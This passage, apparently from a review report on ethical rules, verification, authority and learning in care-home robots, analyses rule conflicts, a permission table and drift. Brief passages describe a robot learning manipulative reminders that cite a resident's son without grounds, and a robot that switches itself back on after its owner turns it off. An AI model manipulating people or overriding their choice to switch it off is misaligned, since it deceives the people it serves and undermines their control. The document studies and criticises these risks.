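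Calinescu and colleagues give the length of this ban as four minutes in their table of rules but three in their explanation of the conflict. They resolve the conflict by cutting the ban to one minute. The timeline shows all three versions, in minutes and seconds after the fall.

| | 0:00–0:30 | 0:30–1:00 | 1:00–2:30 | 2:30–3:00 | 3:00–4:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke rule | No alarm yet | Call due | Call due | Too late | Too late |
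| Four-minute ban | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Three-minute ban | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| One-minute ban | Banned | Banned | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Either of the longer bans forces the robot to break one of the rules, but the one-minute ban leaves it 90 seconds in which it can obey both.

More generally, if the alarm sounds *a* minutes after the fall and the ban lasts *B* minutes, the robot is stuck when

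a + 2 < B.

A four-minute ban therefore causes a conflict if the alarm sounds in the first two minutes, and a three-minute ban does so if it sounds in the first minute. The paper describes a conflict whenever the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall, which is too broad for either length. A one-minute ban always ends before a two-minute deadline that starts at or after the fall, so the discrepancy between the table and the text doesn't affect the solution.

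But the order of events matters. Suppose the alarm sounds first, the robot delays its call, and the man falls 90 seconds later and refuses help. The robot has 30 seconds left to call about the smoke but isn't allowed to call for a minute. It can avoid this conflict by calling as soon as the alarm sounds.

When a man has clearly refused help, the shorter ban also protects his refusal for only one minute instead of four, and after that nothing in the rule stops the robot from calling anyway. A more direct repair would keep the four minutes and add "unless the smoke alarm is sounding". Calinescu and colleagues do something similar when they describe the working robot, where the smoke rule takes priority over the ban. That exception should be in the written rule too, where the people who agreed to the rule can see it.

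### The person who does not answer

The fall rule has a more dangerous flaw, even without a smoke alarm. An unconscious person cannot agree to anything, so the robot treats them as if they had refused. It must not call for help during the ban, and no rule requires it to call afterwards.

The revised rule applies the ban only if the person does not agree and is responsive.

| What the person on the floor does | Original rule | Revised rule |
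|---|---|---|
| Agrees to a call | Call within four minutes | Call within four minutes |
| Refuses | No call for four minutes | No call for one minute |
| Does not respond | No call for four minutes | Call within four minutes |

To follow this rule, the robot needs a new capability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and using a trained model to detect an answer. If Mrs Hale slips without her hearing aid in and does not hear the question, the robot will call for help she may not want. That mistake is much less serious than leaving an unconscious person on the floor. A resident who only groans is harder to classify. If the robot counts the groan as a response but not as agreement, the rule bars it from calling for help, even though the resident may be badly hurt.

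The old flaw can also return when a programmer codes the rule. Calinescu and colleagues describe a software guardrail that blocks the call unless the person agrees, but they don't mention whether the person is responsive. A robot programmed from that description instead of the revised rule would again leave unconscious people without help.

### Enforcing the rules while the robot runs

Developers can use rules in training, by labelling examples of falls with and without the person's agreement, but training doesn't guarantee that the robot will obey them. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, therefore put the rules in a separate program outside the robot's main software. The program monitors the robot's sensor readings, translates them into conditions such as "the room is too warm" (26°C or more), works out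 which rules apply, and sends the robot tasks that override the ones it had planned. Engineers can update the rules separately, as with other external safeguards, but this doesn't settle who may order a change.

They wrote nine rules for a humanoid that helps people with diabetes exercise and keep to a diet in a rehabilitation centre. Under one rule, the robot closes the door before starting a session with a patient who values privacy. If the room is too warm, it asks the patient for permission to leave the door open. If the patient refuses, it closes the door and alerts a nurse instead of starting the session.

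Four academics reviewed the rules in interviews and found them generally clear and correct. They also changed some, and one prompted a new rule that if a patient complains of being tired during exercise, the robot encourages them unless they prefer to exercise in silence. All four had published research on SLEEC rules and worked in fields related to computer science. A diabetes nurse might have pointed out that tiredness can be a sign of low blood sugar, in which case encouragement is the wrong response.

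For the main test, the researchers generated 750 situations by giving random values to the conditions in the rules. A small wheeled robot, a TurtleBot 4, ran a program that simulated the humanoid's sensors and movements. The enforcement program selected the expected action in all 750. Instructions arrived an average of 76 milliseconds after the conditions changed, and 104 at most. A robot moving at half a metre per second travels about five centimetres in 104 milliseconds. That delay hardly matters for deciding whether to close a door, but preventing collisions still requires the faster safety layer.

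In a further 5,500 tests with artificial rules, the time needed to evaluate the rules roughly quadrupled each time the number of clauses doubled. This is unlikely to matter in a care home, because evaluation took only around three milliseconds with about as many rules as the rehabilitation robot has, and about 15 milliseconds with 40 rules.

The perfect score shows that the program applies the rules as its designers interpret them, but that interpretation can cause trouble. In their code, an "unless" clause takes effect only if all the earlier ones in the same rule also apply. The mealtime rule tells the robot to:

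- remind a patient who isn't ready to eat;
- wake the patient gently if they are asleep;
- let them sleep if they are in REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams;
- alert a nurse if they are at risk of hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar.

Under this reading, the robot alerts the nurse about hypoglycaemia only if the patient is also in REM sleep. A patient who is awake and at risk just gets a reminder to eat. Calinescu and colleagues seem to read "unless" differently, so that the last exception that applies decides what the robot does. On their reading, the robot would alert the nurse in both cases. The 750 tests could not reveal this problem because the researchers worked out the expected actions from the same interpretation as the code.

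The exercise rule works the same way, but by design. If a patient stops early because something hurts, the robot first encourages them to continue, then asks on its screen how they want to proceed, and only then suspends the session and alerts a nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues consider this proportionate and think severe problems should be handled by the robot's main program. A home should check that the program does handle them.

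The researchers also ran the exercise rule on ARI, a humanoid robot, which took the correct actions. But the prototype on ARI doesn't yet support time limits, so it can't carry out an instruction such as "wake the patient within five minutes, otherwise alert a nurse". In the main test, the enforcement program ran on a separate computer connected by Wi-Fi. A buyer should ask what a robot set up this way does when the connection drops.

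### What formal verification has proved

Tests cover only the situations someone tries. Formal verification uses mathematics to determine whether a model of the robot can break a rule in any sequence of events the model allows.

For ALMI, engineers draw the robot's decision-making as a diagram in a language called RoboChart. Software translates the diagram into mathematical form and checks it against the rules. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a design in which the robot finishes its current job before dealing with an emergency. The software finds a sequence in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The robot takes three minutes to abandon the ingredients and two more to confirm that the user agrees and make the call, which exceeds the rule's four-minute limit.

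A tester might never have tried a fall at exactly that moment. The result also shows the engineers what to change. Once the diagram passes the check, other tools can generate the robot's code from it, which reduces the risk of a programmer introducing a new error.

Other verification work deals with probabilities. *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) describes a robot arm that helps someone put on a jacket. Engineers model the task as a Markov chain, a set of steps with a probability of moving from each one to the next. They work out formulas in advance for the chance of success or failure, and the robot fills in current estimates while it works.

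Suppose the jacket snags with probability *p* on each attempt and the robot may try twice. It fails only if the jacket snags both times, so its chance of success is

1 − p².

If *p* is 0.1, the robot succeeds 99% of the time. If the person is restless and *p* rises to 0.3, this falls to 91%. A robot that must be at least 95% likely to succeed would then need to change its plan or call a carer. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how the formula lets the robot recheck the requirement almost instantly, without analysing the whole task again.

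Both kinds of proof concern a model. The dressing model, for instance, covers the high-level decisions, while separate software moves the arm, monitors the force and responds when the person reports pain. The proof applies to the real robot only as far as the model matches that software and the person's behaviour.

### What the robot fails to notice

In the proof about ALMI, "human on floor" is an event that the robot receives. If the camera misses a fall behind the sofa, the robot receives no event and the rule doesn't apply, so a robot that never detected any falls would still comply with the rule.

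Suppose a robot detects 95% of falls and correctly understands 90% of the answers when it asks whether to call for help. If these errors are independent, it follows the rule as intended in about 86% of falls (0.95 × 0.90), even if the proof of its decision-making is flawless. These figures are invented too, so a buyer should ask for real ones, measured with older people in rooms like those in the home.

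Conditions such as "undressed" and "distressed" are harder still to detect, because somebody first has to define them. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) defines such conditions using scores from 0 to 1. In its example, a user gives a top 0.4, trousers or a skirt 0.5 and a nightgown 0.8, and counts as dressed at 0.8 or more. A top and trousers score 0.9, so the robot may open the curtains, but a top alone is not enough. Another user could choose different scores.

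To estimate distress, the robot combines the person's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature into a score, and treats anything above 0.6 as high distress. In one worked example the score is 0.635, so the robot would open the curtains even if the person were undressed. Assadi and Inverardi did not test their method on people. A resident who has a fever or has just exercised might get a high score without being distressed, so asking residents how they feel would often be more reliable than relying on these measurements.

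Calinescu and colleagues accept that reliable detection is difficult and can require more computing power than a robot has. They propose cancelling a robot that cannot detect what its rules depend on. They also suggest testing detection in a detailed simulation of the robot and its surroundings, but say that researchers have not yet formally linked such simulations to the rules.

### Learning after the proof

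Detection usually relies on learned components, which are much harder to prove correct. Engineers can list the few dozen steps in a diagram of ALMI's decisions, but not every image a camera might produce, and they cannot define exactly which images show a fall.

A proof applies only to the version of the robot that the engineers modelled, so it may no longer hold if the robot keeps learning. If the robot later learns to finish its errands before responding to anything else, the five-minute delay could return without anyone changing a rule.

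De Sanctis and colleagues' enforcement program doesn't depend on how the robot makes its decisions, so its rules, such as a manufacturer's speed cap, apply whatever the robot learns. But the program relies on the robot's own sensors, so it can't correct a learned detector that has become worse at recognising falls or refusals.

A robot may learn only after delivery that a resident's customs or preferences call for different behaviour. According to Calinescu and colleagues, nobody yet knows how to let the robot adapt its rules while keeping the guarantees that engineers proved beforehand.

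### Cases that no rule covers

People cannot write a rule for everything that might happen in a care home. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing making this point, and acknowledge that developers have no formal test for whether a set of rules is complete enough.

Rules can also fail partway through a task. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) analyses a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. If the patient withdraws consent to full monitoring while the system is tracking them outdoors, one rule requires it to stop and another requires it to continue, so it gets stuck. In another case, a high-risk patient wants privacy and has not agreed to an alert, but a rule requires the system to notify a caregiver. When the system cannot resolve such a conflict within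 the limits people have given it, Silva Junior and colleagues want people to decide, either during design or when the conflict arises, and to record their reasons.

Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* that people make the moral choice beforehand and the robot only carries it out. This is their reply to the objection that a machine should not be making moral choices at all. In their example of refused medication, people consider how critical and urgent the medication is. Townsend and colleagues ask those people to imagine that they do not know what position they will hold in society, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. A manager setting the home's rules would then have to consider that she might be the resident on the floor.

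This reply is convincing for cases that people foresaw. Writing the rule in advance makes clear who made the choice and gives them more time to think than a night nurse has. But the people who write the rule decide without seeing the resident. If it has no exception for someone like Mr K, whose medicine makes him too sleepy, the robot will still apply it to him.

A home can add a final rule requiring the robot to call a care worker when no other rule applies. This will cover some gaps, but not cases where a rule seems to fit and the robot doesn't detect that the situation is unusual. Residents and staff therefore still need to be able to override a robot that is following its rules correctly.

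## Dividing authority among residents, staff, families and designers

If a resident tells the robot to go away and a care worker tells it to stay, giving both of them an override doesn't settle the conflict. The home has to decide beforehand whose instructions take priority, and for which decisions. In studies that asked residents and care staff about this, most of them small, the two groups disagreed less than one might expect.

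### What staff and residents want

The most detailed accounts come from the two field studies that informed Stegner and colleagues' work on personalisation, both at the same senior living facility in the American Midwest. For *Designing for Caregiving*, Stegner and Mutlu (2022) worked with seven caregivers, all women, and interviewed five of them about a robot that could help with their work. Four of the five wanted the robot to follow a hierarchy of authority. One thought a nurse manager should program its priorities, but caregivers should be able to interrupt it when several residents call at once. Another remembered a resident who had asked for somebody to kill her, an extreme example of a request a robot should refuse.

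These caregivers had encountered robots only in films and other media. For *Situated Participatory Design* (Stegner, Senft and Mutlu, 2023), the researchers brought in a Stretch robot and worked with nine residents aged 77 to 94. Each resident who stayed in the study designed a task for the robot in an hour-long session. The robot performed the task on two later days, while two researchers steered it and typed its speech from out of sight. Three caregivers then commented on the designs in half-hour interviews. All three wanted some supervision over the robot but also thought residents should be able to make requests. They worried about requests that could cause harm, such as asking for a food that reacts with a resident's medicine.

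Most of the residents changed their minds once the robot was doing the job. One had wanted it to deliver the mail in silence, then found they couldn't see what it was doing and asked for spoken updates. Another gave up on newspaper deliveries because the paper came late, and had the robot bring ice for an afternoon cocktail instead. A home that asks residents for instructions only on the day the robot arrives will therefore record many instructions that residents no longer want a week later.

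Stegner and Mutlu suggest a hierarchy in which a "super user" would set the robot's routine, other caregivers could add tasks during a shift, and the robot would refer any request outside a resident's prescribed care to a caregiver. If a resident with diabetes asked for candy, for example, the robot would explain that it has to check first. It could also ask the caregiver how to handle such requests in future.

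Requiring a robot to ask staff before it brings a resident chocolate protects someone who doesn't understand the risk. But a resident who does understand it could ask a visitor to bring her chocolate, and the staff would have no right to stop her. If the robot must always ask, the staff gain a veto they didn't have before. If it also turns their answer into a standing rule, one hurried caregiver's "no" could last for years. A request for a cocktail raises the same problem, since many medicines react with alcohol.

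Nursing staff elsewhere seem more divided. *Nursing Staff's Perspectives of Care Robots for Assisted Living Facilities* (Trainum, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 15 studies. In two, staff argued that they should have ultimate control to keep residents safe. In three others, they were more concerned about residents' autonomy and dignity. Six studies mentioned an emergency shut-off button as a way to improve both safety and autonomy.

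The evidence for staff control is weaker than this count suggests. One of the two studies is Stegner and Mutlu's, and the participants in the other were nursing and medical students. The later study with Stretch is counted as supporting autonomy, although its caregivers also wanted supervision. The same person can hold both views, and a questionnaire that forces a choice between them would hide that.

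In *The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions on the Use of Humanoid Robots*, Tobis, Piasek-Skupna and colleagues (2023) surveyed 48 older adults attending day care units in Poland and 53 caregivers, some of them students. Participants met a TIAGo robot for 60 to 90 minutes in groups of 12 to 20, then rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Older adults | Caregivers |
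|---|---|---|
| The older person should have control over the robot | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| The older person should be able to switch it off, for example when friends visit | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Older adults should be able to choose its functions and disable others | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| If its owner switches it off, it should switch itself back on after a time | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| It may tell a relative or caregiver about the person's behaviour or health problems | 4.7 | 4.4 |
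| Older adults are able to manage with the robot | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The differences in the first five rows are statistically significant, but both groups agreed with all five statements. Older people also gave higher scores to statements unrelated to control, such as that the robot should be a companion, so part of the gap may reflect their greater enthusiasm for the robot. They wanted control but doubted that people their age could manage the robot. They also liked the idea of a robot that switches itself back on, but anyone who had switched it off for privacy would not want this.

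The participants lived in the community, so the survey provides little evidence about people who depend on staff all day. Its questions also covered control in general and included no case in which someone's wishes and safety conflict. Bedaf, Draper and colleagues (2016) presented such a conflict in *Can a Service Robot Which Supports Independent Living of Older People Disobey a Command?*, using a scenario about a robot that coaches people to regain abilities. According to Tobis and colleagues, family and professional carers disagreed about whether older people should be in charge, mainly because of safety.

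### The power of deployers and designers

Other people decide what the robot can be told to do before anyone at the home argues over an instruction. Cameron, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Social Triad Model*, argue that researchers pay too much attention to the user and the robot and too little to the deployer. The deployer sets the robot's tasks and limits and may receive the information it collects, so a user's trust in the robot depends partly on trust in the deployer. In this model, the deployer is whoever the user holds responsible for the robot. For Mrs Hale, that may be the nurse rather than the organisation named on the contract.

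Cameron and colleagues base the model partly on their difficulties with three planned experiments. In each, people were to guide a robot arm over a set of tubes to pick out bolts. University volunteers had few worries, but workers at a manufacturing firm feared that managers would use a poor performance to choose whom to make redundant. The workers took part after the researchers held workshops with them and promised that the firm would see only combined results. The third experiment, at an aerospace company where the union was already in dispute with management over automation, never took place.

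The robot and task were the same, but the workers had a different view of who stood behind them. Cameron and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has formally tested the model, and the workplaces differed in other ways. Their evidence on care comes from a workshop where 11 people aged 18 to 30 built LEGO models of robots giving care. Some imagined a robot that would keep their secrets better than a person. When the researchers asked them to reverse their stories, one realised that a manager could exploit the information the robot held.

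Even if the model turns out to be incomplete, a home should tell residents who receives what the robot records, and tell staff whether managers will use its logs to judge their work. Otherwise a care worker may avoid pressing stop because each press leaves a record of a delay.

Designers' choices limit how much control a home can give its residents. If the robot has only one administrator password, the home can't give residents settings of their own. If the robot can be paused only from a tablet at the nurses' station, residents can't pause it themselves. In *Ethical Design of Social Robots in Aged Care*, Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues (2023) reviewed 18 studies of humanoid robots in residential care and concluded that designers are a party to care, along with the older person, the caregiver and the robot. They cite interviews by other researchers in which most roboticists' values centred on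 engineering principles, so a designer may never have considered who should be able to pause the robot.

Yuan and colleagues draw on the same care ethics as van Wynsberghe. For a designer, paying attention to how people receive care means continuing to respond to them after the robot is delivered. In one of the studies they reviewed, staff complained about short battery life and weak Wi-Fi. The researchers fixed both and built a tool that let staff write programs for the robot without connecting to it.

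Designers have duties as a party to care, but they have no say in when Mrs Hale gets up. If a manufacturer changes her reminders overnight because customers elsewhere prefer the new style, it has made a decision that belongs to her. It should let the home and its residents accept or refuse the change.

### A resident who wants to keep a fall secret

Suppose Mrs Hale slips in the corridor on her way back from therapy. After a minute she pulls herself up by the handrail, says she is fine and tells the robot not to report it. ALMI's rules covered a person still on the floor who might need help at once. Mrs Hale is back on her feet, so the question is who should be told about the fall.

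One answer is that the resident decides, and the robot does not report her stumbles. It is her body, and Sorell and Draper (2014) rank autonomy above safety, which supports this answer. Also, if the robot reports every stumble, she may send it away before she walks anywhere, and then nobody will know when she has a serious fall.

A resident who asks a robot to keep her fall secret may not have the facts she needs to make that decision. If she hit her head and takes a blood thinner, she could be bleeding inside her skull and feel well for hours. The robot can't examine her and may not have a record of her medications. It also can't keep the fall secret if it's already in a log that the manager can read. If she slipped on a wet floor, others could slip too, but the robot can report the puddle without mentioning her.

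Another answer is that staff decide, because they are responsible for residents' safety, so the robot reports every fall. A nurse can check for a head injury in a few minutes. The older people in the Polish survey strongly accepted that a robot might tell a relative or caregiver about health problems, even more than the caregivers did, but they were not rating a robot that had been told not to. Staff can also use the report for more than treating the resident. A home that fears blame might put her in a wheelchair for the next walk, which could be what she feared. Responsibility for her safety gives staff a good reason to know about the fall, but a much weaker reason to decide how she moves around afterwards.

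A third approach gives different people authority over different tasks. Stegner and Mutlu suggest that safety-related tasks might be inflexible while the robot adapts to residents' preferences in others. This works well for clear cases such as the volume of the robot's voice. A report of a fall concerns both safety and privacy, so whoever classifies it decides whether the resident's preference applies. The home can avoid this by considering the report to each recipient separately. Telling the nurse on duty is mainly a safety matter, while telling Mrs Hale's son is mainly a privacy matter because he is two hours away and can't examine her.

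The remaining position is that other people should help Mrs Hale decide, rather than decide for her or leave her to decide alone. Li (2022) calls this relational autonomy in *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era*, a doctoral thesis from Delft that draws on care ethics and Confucian philosophy to argue that people make their choices within relationships and often need help to make them. On this view, somebody should ask Mrs Hale why she wants to keep the fall secret. She may be afraid that her son will insist on a move to a nursing ward. If a nurse tells her that one slip won't lead to that, she may no longer mind reporting it.

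Li also warns that robots can remove some of the relationships that autonomy depends on. The thesis discusses KOMPAÏ, a robot with a walking frame that lets people walk without waiting for a caregiver. This makes them more independent, but they may lose one of their few chances to talk to someone.

Relational autonomy gives the best account of what should happen over the next hour, but it doesn't tell the robot what to do immediately. The robot can't get Mrs Hale a nurse's support without telling the nurse, which she asked it not to do. Support can also turn into pressure. If three people gently explain why she should tell her son, she may be less free than if one person forbids her to keep the secret.

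A reasonable rule for this home is that the robot reports any fall to the nurse on duty and to nobody else. It tells Mrs Hale at the time: "I have to tell the nurse, but I won't tell your family." The nurse checks her and asks what she wants. If she understands the risks, she decides whether her son hears about the fall and whether she walks to therapy the next day. The home explains this rule to residents before they first use the robot, so that nobody confides in it believing it will keep a fall secret. Some residents will still object, and they should be free to walk without the robot.

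A private home may have no nurse for the robot to tell. The resident can choose a contact in advance, perhaps a neighbour instead of a son, and decide which falls the robot should report. Keeping a fall secret is riskier there, but nobody else in the house has a professional duty to overrule her.

### Dementia and changing capacity

All the residents who worked with Stretch could give informed consent themselves, so that study can't show how to divide authority when a resident can't consent. *Independent Living for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Sirizi, Sabet and colleagues, 2025) reviews 16 studies that included 284 older people with mild cognitive impairment or dementia. Robots seemed to give people more control in some studies by helping them remember and manage tasks, but participants in others feared that robots would limit their choices. People also worried about robots collecting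 health information without proper consent, and some felt that a robot was watching them even when it was inactive. Several studies were very small or gave people only a brief look at a robot, so they can't show which effect is more common.

To give consent, a person has to understand what she is agreeing to, remember it long enough to weigh it up, and communicate a choice. If Mrs Hale develops dementia, she might well be able to decide whether she wants company on the way to therapy, but not whether the manufacturer may keep recordings of how she walks. Li criticises treating autonomy as all or nothing, so that a person who can't make every decision loses the right to make any. The home should instead consider each decision separately.

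A resident's capacity to make decisions may vary with the time of day. If she is clearest after breakfast, a care worker should discuss the robot with her then. When she is confused in the late afternoon, the robot can still follow her wishes on small things, such as stopping at the window, and refer larger changes to a care worker. Staff should review this arrangement regularly, because confusion can be temporary.

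A person who can't consent may still be able to assent, which means showing that she is willing. Mrs Hale might smile at the robot and set off beside it. If she turns away, pushes it or starts to cry, the robot should withdraw and call a care worker unless there is an emergency, even if somebody with legal authority has agreed to its use. Agreement in advance doesn't reliably predict how someone will feel when the robot is in the room. One resident in the study with Stretch was curious about the idea and smiled when the robot came in, but became so distressed as it moved around that they left the study. That resident could explain the problem, but a person with advanced dementia may only be able to show distress through her behaviour.

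When a resident can't make a decision herself, a representative may make it for her. Who that is depends on the country and on any documents she has signed. A son doesn't automatically have this authority, and someone who manages her money may have no say over her care. The home should record what the representative may decide and set the robot's permissions to match.

A representative can ask what Mrs Hale would have chosen or what would be best for her now, and the answers may differ. For example, she may always have disliked gadgets but now have no one else to walk with. Her own past statements are usually the best evidence of what she would have chosen, so the home should ask residents about the robot while they can still answer. It can ask who may see their records, whom the robot should tell about a fall, and whether it may keep learning from them if they become confused.

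People disagree about how far such advance wishes should bind anyone. Some would follow them because Mrs Hale knew her own values and wanted them to guide her care after she could no longer defend them. Others object that she could not know what dementia would be like, and that the woman she is today has to live with the decision. Robots add another difficulty because their functions change between models. Her consent to a machine that said good morning and walked beside her would not cover the camera that a later model uses to analyse her face.

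How a resident with dementia feels around the robot is a separate question from what happens to her information. If the robot now frightens her, the home should keep it away, even if she once welcomed it. If she once said she would never want a robot near her but is now delighted when it arrives, sending it away would deprive her of a harmless pleasure for the sake of a wish she no longer remembers. But enjoying the robot does not mean she agrees to be recorded. If she refused recordings when she understood them, the home should still honor her refusal.

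### When family and resident disagree

If Mrs Hale can make the decision herself, her son can't overrule her, even if he pays the bills. He may want a message after every walk because he lives far away and worries. Stegner and colleagues note that distant relatives may want more updates than caregivers, who don't want alerts about every small thing. The home can suggest a weekly message that Mrs Hale approves, and if she refuses that too, her son can telephone her.

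If a resident can't make a decision and her son is her representative, he makes it for her, but he should be guided by her wishes rather than his own peace of mind. If her daughter is the representative, the son doesn't have the final say, but he is still worth listening to because he may know things about his mother that nobody else does.

The home is under economic pressure to use a robot it has paid for, so it isn't neutral in these arguments. If the home and a representative can't reach a compromise, someone independent should help them settle the matter, such as an advocate, an ethics committee or, where the law requires it, a court. Until then, a care worker rather than the robot should walk with Mrs Hale. She may miss a session on a day with too few staff, so the home should try to resolve the dispute quickly.

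In private homes, the relative who sets up the robot often ends up in charge of it without anyone deciding this. Stegner and Mutlu cite a smart-home trial in which older people with cognitive impairments enjoyed using a robot called Hector, while their relatives wanted to set it up and control it. A daughter who holds the only password can change her mother's reminders from another city. The supplier should give the mother her own account, and the robot should notify her whenever somebody changes a setting.

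### A permission table for the home

Li recommends defining nurses' roles and responsibilities as clearly as possible before they start working with robots. The same should be done for everyone else who has some control over the robots. This is one possible arrangement for the imaginary home, where the nurse manager acts for the company that runs it.

| Action | Resident | Care worker on duty | Nurse manager | Family | Manufacturer |
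|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request a task | For herself | For any resident | For any resident | Through staff | No |
| Pause or stop the robot | Always | Always | Always | When present | Only for a dangerous fault, telling the home at once |
| Change a resident's routine | Her own | For one shift, if she agrees | Permanently, if she agrees | May suggest changes | No |
| Switch on learning | Must agree before it learns about her | No, but may switch it off | Yes, for residents who have agreed | No | No |
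| Read records | Her own | Those needed for the shift | Those needed to investigate a problem | What the resident allows | Fault reports without names |
| Alter a safety limit | May ask for a stricter one | May tighten it for one shift | May tighten it, or loosen it within the manufacturer's range | No | Sets the outer range |

If Mrs Hale can't make one of these decisions, her representative makes it for her, as far as the law allows. This doesn't apply to the second row. Mrs Hale can always stop the robot herself, however confused she is, because she may be the first to notice that something is wrong.

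The table gives several people power over the same action, so the home also needs an order of priority:

1. An instruction to stop comes before any other instruction.
2. A safety limit comes before a request.
3. On matters that affect only one resident, her instruction comes before anyone else's, unless a care worker believes that she doesn't understand the decision or that serious harm is likely.
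4. When two residents want the robot, it goes first to the one with the more urgent need, then to whoever booked it, then to whoever asked first.
5. When two members of staff disagree, the nurse in charge of the shift decides.

Suppose the robot is due to take Mrs Hale to therapy at 9:50. At 9:48, another resident asks it to walk him back to his room, and a care worker tells it to take a third resident to see the visiting doctor, who leaves at ten. Under the fourth rule, the robot goes with the third resident because the doctor can't wait. It tells Mrs Hale that it will be late and asks a care worker to walk with her. The man who wants to go back to his room comes last. If the care worker had wanted the third resident taken first only for convenience, Mrs Hale's booking would have come first.

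The robot will often misjudge which tasks are urgent, so a care worker should be able to reorder them with one tap and a short reason. If the reasons show that the same quiet resident is always helped last, the home should change the rule that sets the order.

The first rule, which lets residents stop the robot, can also be abused. A resident who dislikes the robot could stop it whenever it passes with somebody else. It should still stop, because it can't tell whether she is reacting to danger or just dislikes it, but a care worker can restart it after checking that the way is clear. If the resident stops it in her own room, only she can restart it there, unless she needs urgent help.

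Stricter limits also need an end date. A night nurse who is worried about a resident's balance might halve the robot's walking speed for him. If nobody reviews the change, he may spend months walking behind a robot that is slower than he is. The change should expire at the end of the nurse's shift unless the nurse manager confirms it after talking to the resident.

Dividing authority this way requires the robot to know who is giving an instruction. Staff can wear badges, but residents may forget or swap theirs, and some will refuse face recognition because it requires a camera and stored images. The robot can accept small requests from anyone and ask for identification only before it shows records or changes a setting. Stopping it should never require identification. Before buying, the home can ask the supplier to set up the permissions table for two residents and a care worker, then have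 each person try an action that only one of the others is allowed to take.

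## Limiting what the robot learns in use

Suppose the home tests its robot in January, and the nurse manager accepts it because it stops 1.2 metres from each resident, walks at half a metre per second and calls a nurse when someone falls. By June the robot has learned from several thousand walks. Any of those behaviours may have changed, and nobody has retested them.

### How behaviour changes after approval

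Drift is a gradual change in behaviour that nobody chose. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues describe how care robots could use months of feedback to adjust when they remind people, how they navigate and when they call for help. Meanwhile, residents' mobility and preferences change, staff move the furniture, and sensors age. A robot that labels its own training data can also mislabel it and then learn the error. The field lacks methods to measure how reliability declines over time, or how that decline leads to false alarms and missed help.

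Each change the robot learns can be too small to notice. If it walked 1% faster every week, nobody would see a difference from week to week, but after six months it would be moving 30% faster, at 0.65 metres per second instead of 0.5.

In a shared building, the robot may also learn from the wrong person. Suppose Mrs Hale walks at 0.4 metres per second and her neighbour at 0.8, and they sometimes pick up each other's badges. If one in five of the walks recorded as hers were her neighbour's, her average would be 0.48, 20% too fast. Andriella and colleagues warn against reusing a model fitted to one person for somebody else. If the robot files Mrs Hale's habits under her room number, it will apply them to the next person who lives there.

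The robot may keep a habit that is no longer needed, such as walking slowly after Mrs Hale's hip has healed. She could go faster, but she politely keeps to the robot's pace, so the robot gets more evidence on every walk that she is slow. Andriella and colleagues point out that this kind of loop would look like a success in the robot's own measurements, because its predictions about her keep coming true.

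They suggest giving old data less weight over time. If the weight of each observation halves every four weeks, a walk from 12 weeks ago counts one-eighth as much as today's. But this can't help Mrs Hale, because her recent walks are slow too. The robot has to speed up slightly and see whether she follows, or ask her. Andriella and colleagues recommend occasional experiments like this, but want robots to introduce them gradually and openly to people who find unpredictability stressful. They give autistic children as an example, and some residents with dementia might need the same care.

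A robot can also learn to persuade. Suppose it tries different reminders, and "Your son will be so pleased" gets Mrs Hale to therapy more often than "Therapy starts in ten minutes". It will then use the first reminder more, even though it has no information about what her son thinks. Andriella and colleagues define manipulation as exploiting people's thinking or feelings mainly to serve the aims of the system or its designer, and stress that it can be unintentional. They accept influence that is open, serves the person's own goals, and allows the person to refuse.

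A physical robot may be especially good at this. In healthcare research that Andriella and colleagues cite, people followed a robot's instructions more than a tablet's. But other studies they cite found no difference in trust between a robot and an on-screen character or a smart speaker, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Consent to a robot that keeps learning

In *Caregiving robots and ethical reflection*, Michael Decker (2008) uses Immanuel Kant's formula of humanity to examine robot learning in care. The formula requires people to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. Decker regards the robot as a means that takes over something a person used to do, and he asks whether that replacement makes ethical sense as well as technical, economic and legal sense.

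When a robot learns from residents, they also become a means of improving it. Each time Mrs Hale accepts or refuses a reminder, she supplies data that may improve the robot for 39 other residents or for the manufacturer's other customers. This is permissible under Kant's formula, since people use one another's help all the time. But the home must also treat her as someone with purposes of her own, by making sure she knows about the arrangement and can refuse it.

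Decker's 2017 talk *Im Wettbewerb mit Robotern* ("Competing with Robots") quotes more specific recommendations. People can take responsibility for a robot only if they can understand, predict and influence it. When a robot can make some of its own decisions, those affected should know this and consent, expressly or tacitly. In medical treatment and care, their refusal should act as a veto. The 2008 article also mentions a veto, in connection with people's place in the robot's control hierarchy.

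Learning undermines each of these conditions. In January, Mrs Hale could predict what the robot would do after a few walks, but that knowledge goes out of date as the robot learns. Tacit consent is particularly weak, because she can't silently accept a change that is too small to notice. Her veto is also incomplete if the robot can use her refusal to work out a better hour to try, so she needs to be able to refuse the learning as well as the visit.

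The care home can't ask for the resident's consent after every small change in the robot's behaviour, but it can ask her to agree to a range of behaviour and keep the robot within it.

### Setting a budget for change

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues propose that future systems publish "explicit adaptation budgets". They don't define the term, but it could mean a limit on how much and how quickly the robot may change by itself. They also want safe rollback, simple tests for harmful changes, and role-based controls that, like the home's permission table, give residents, relatives and staff different permissions. Researchers still have to test all of these recommendations. The figures here are invented.

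The home first decides which settings may change at all.

| Setting | What the robot may change by itself | What needs a person's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Time of a reminder | Two minutes a week, staying between 5 and 20 minutes before the session | A bigger or quicker change |
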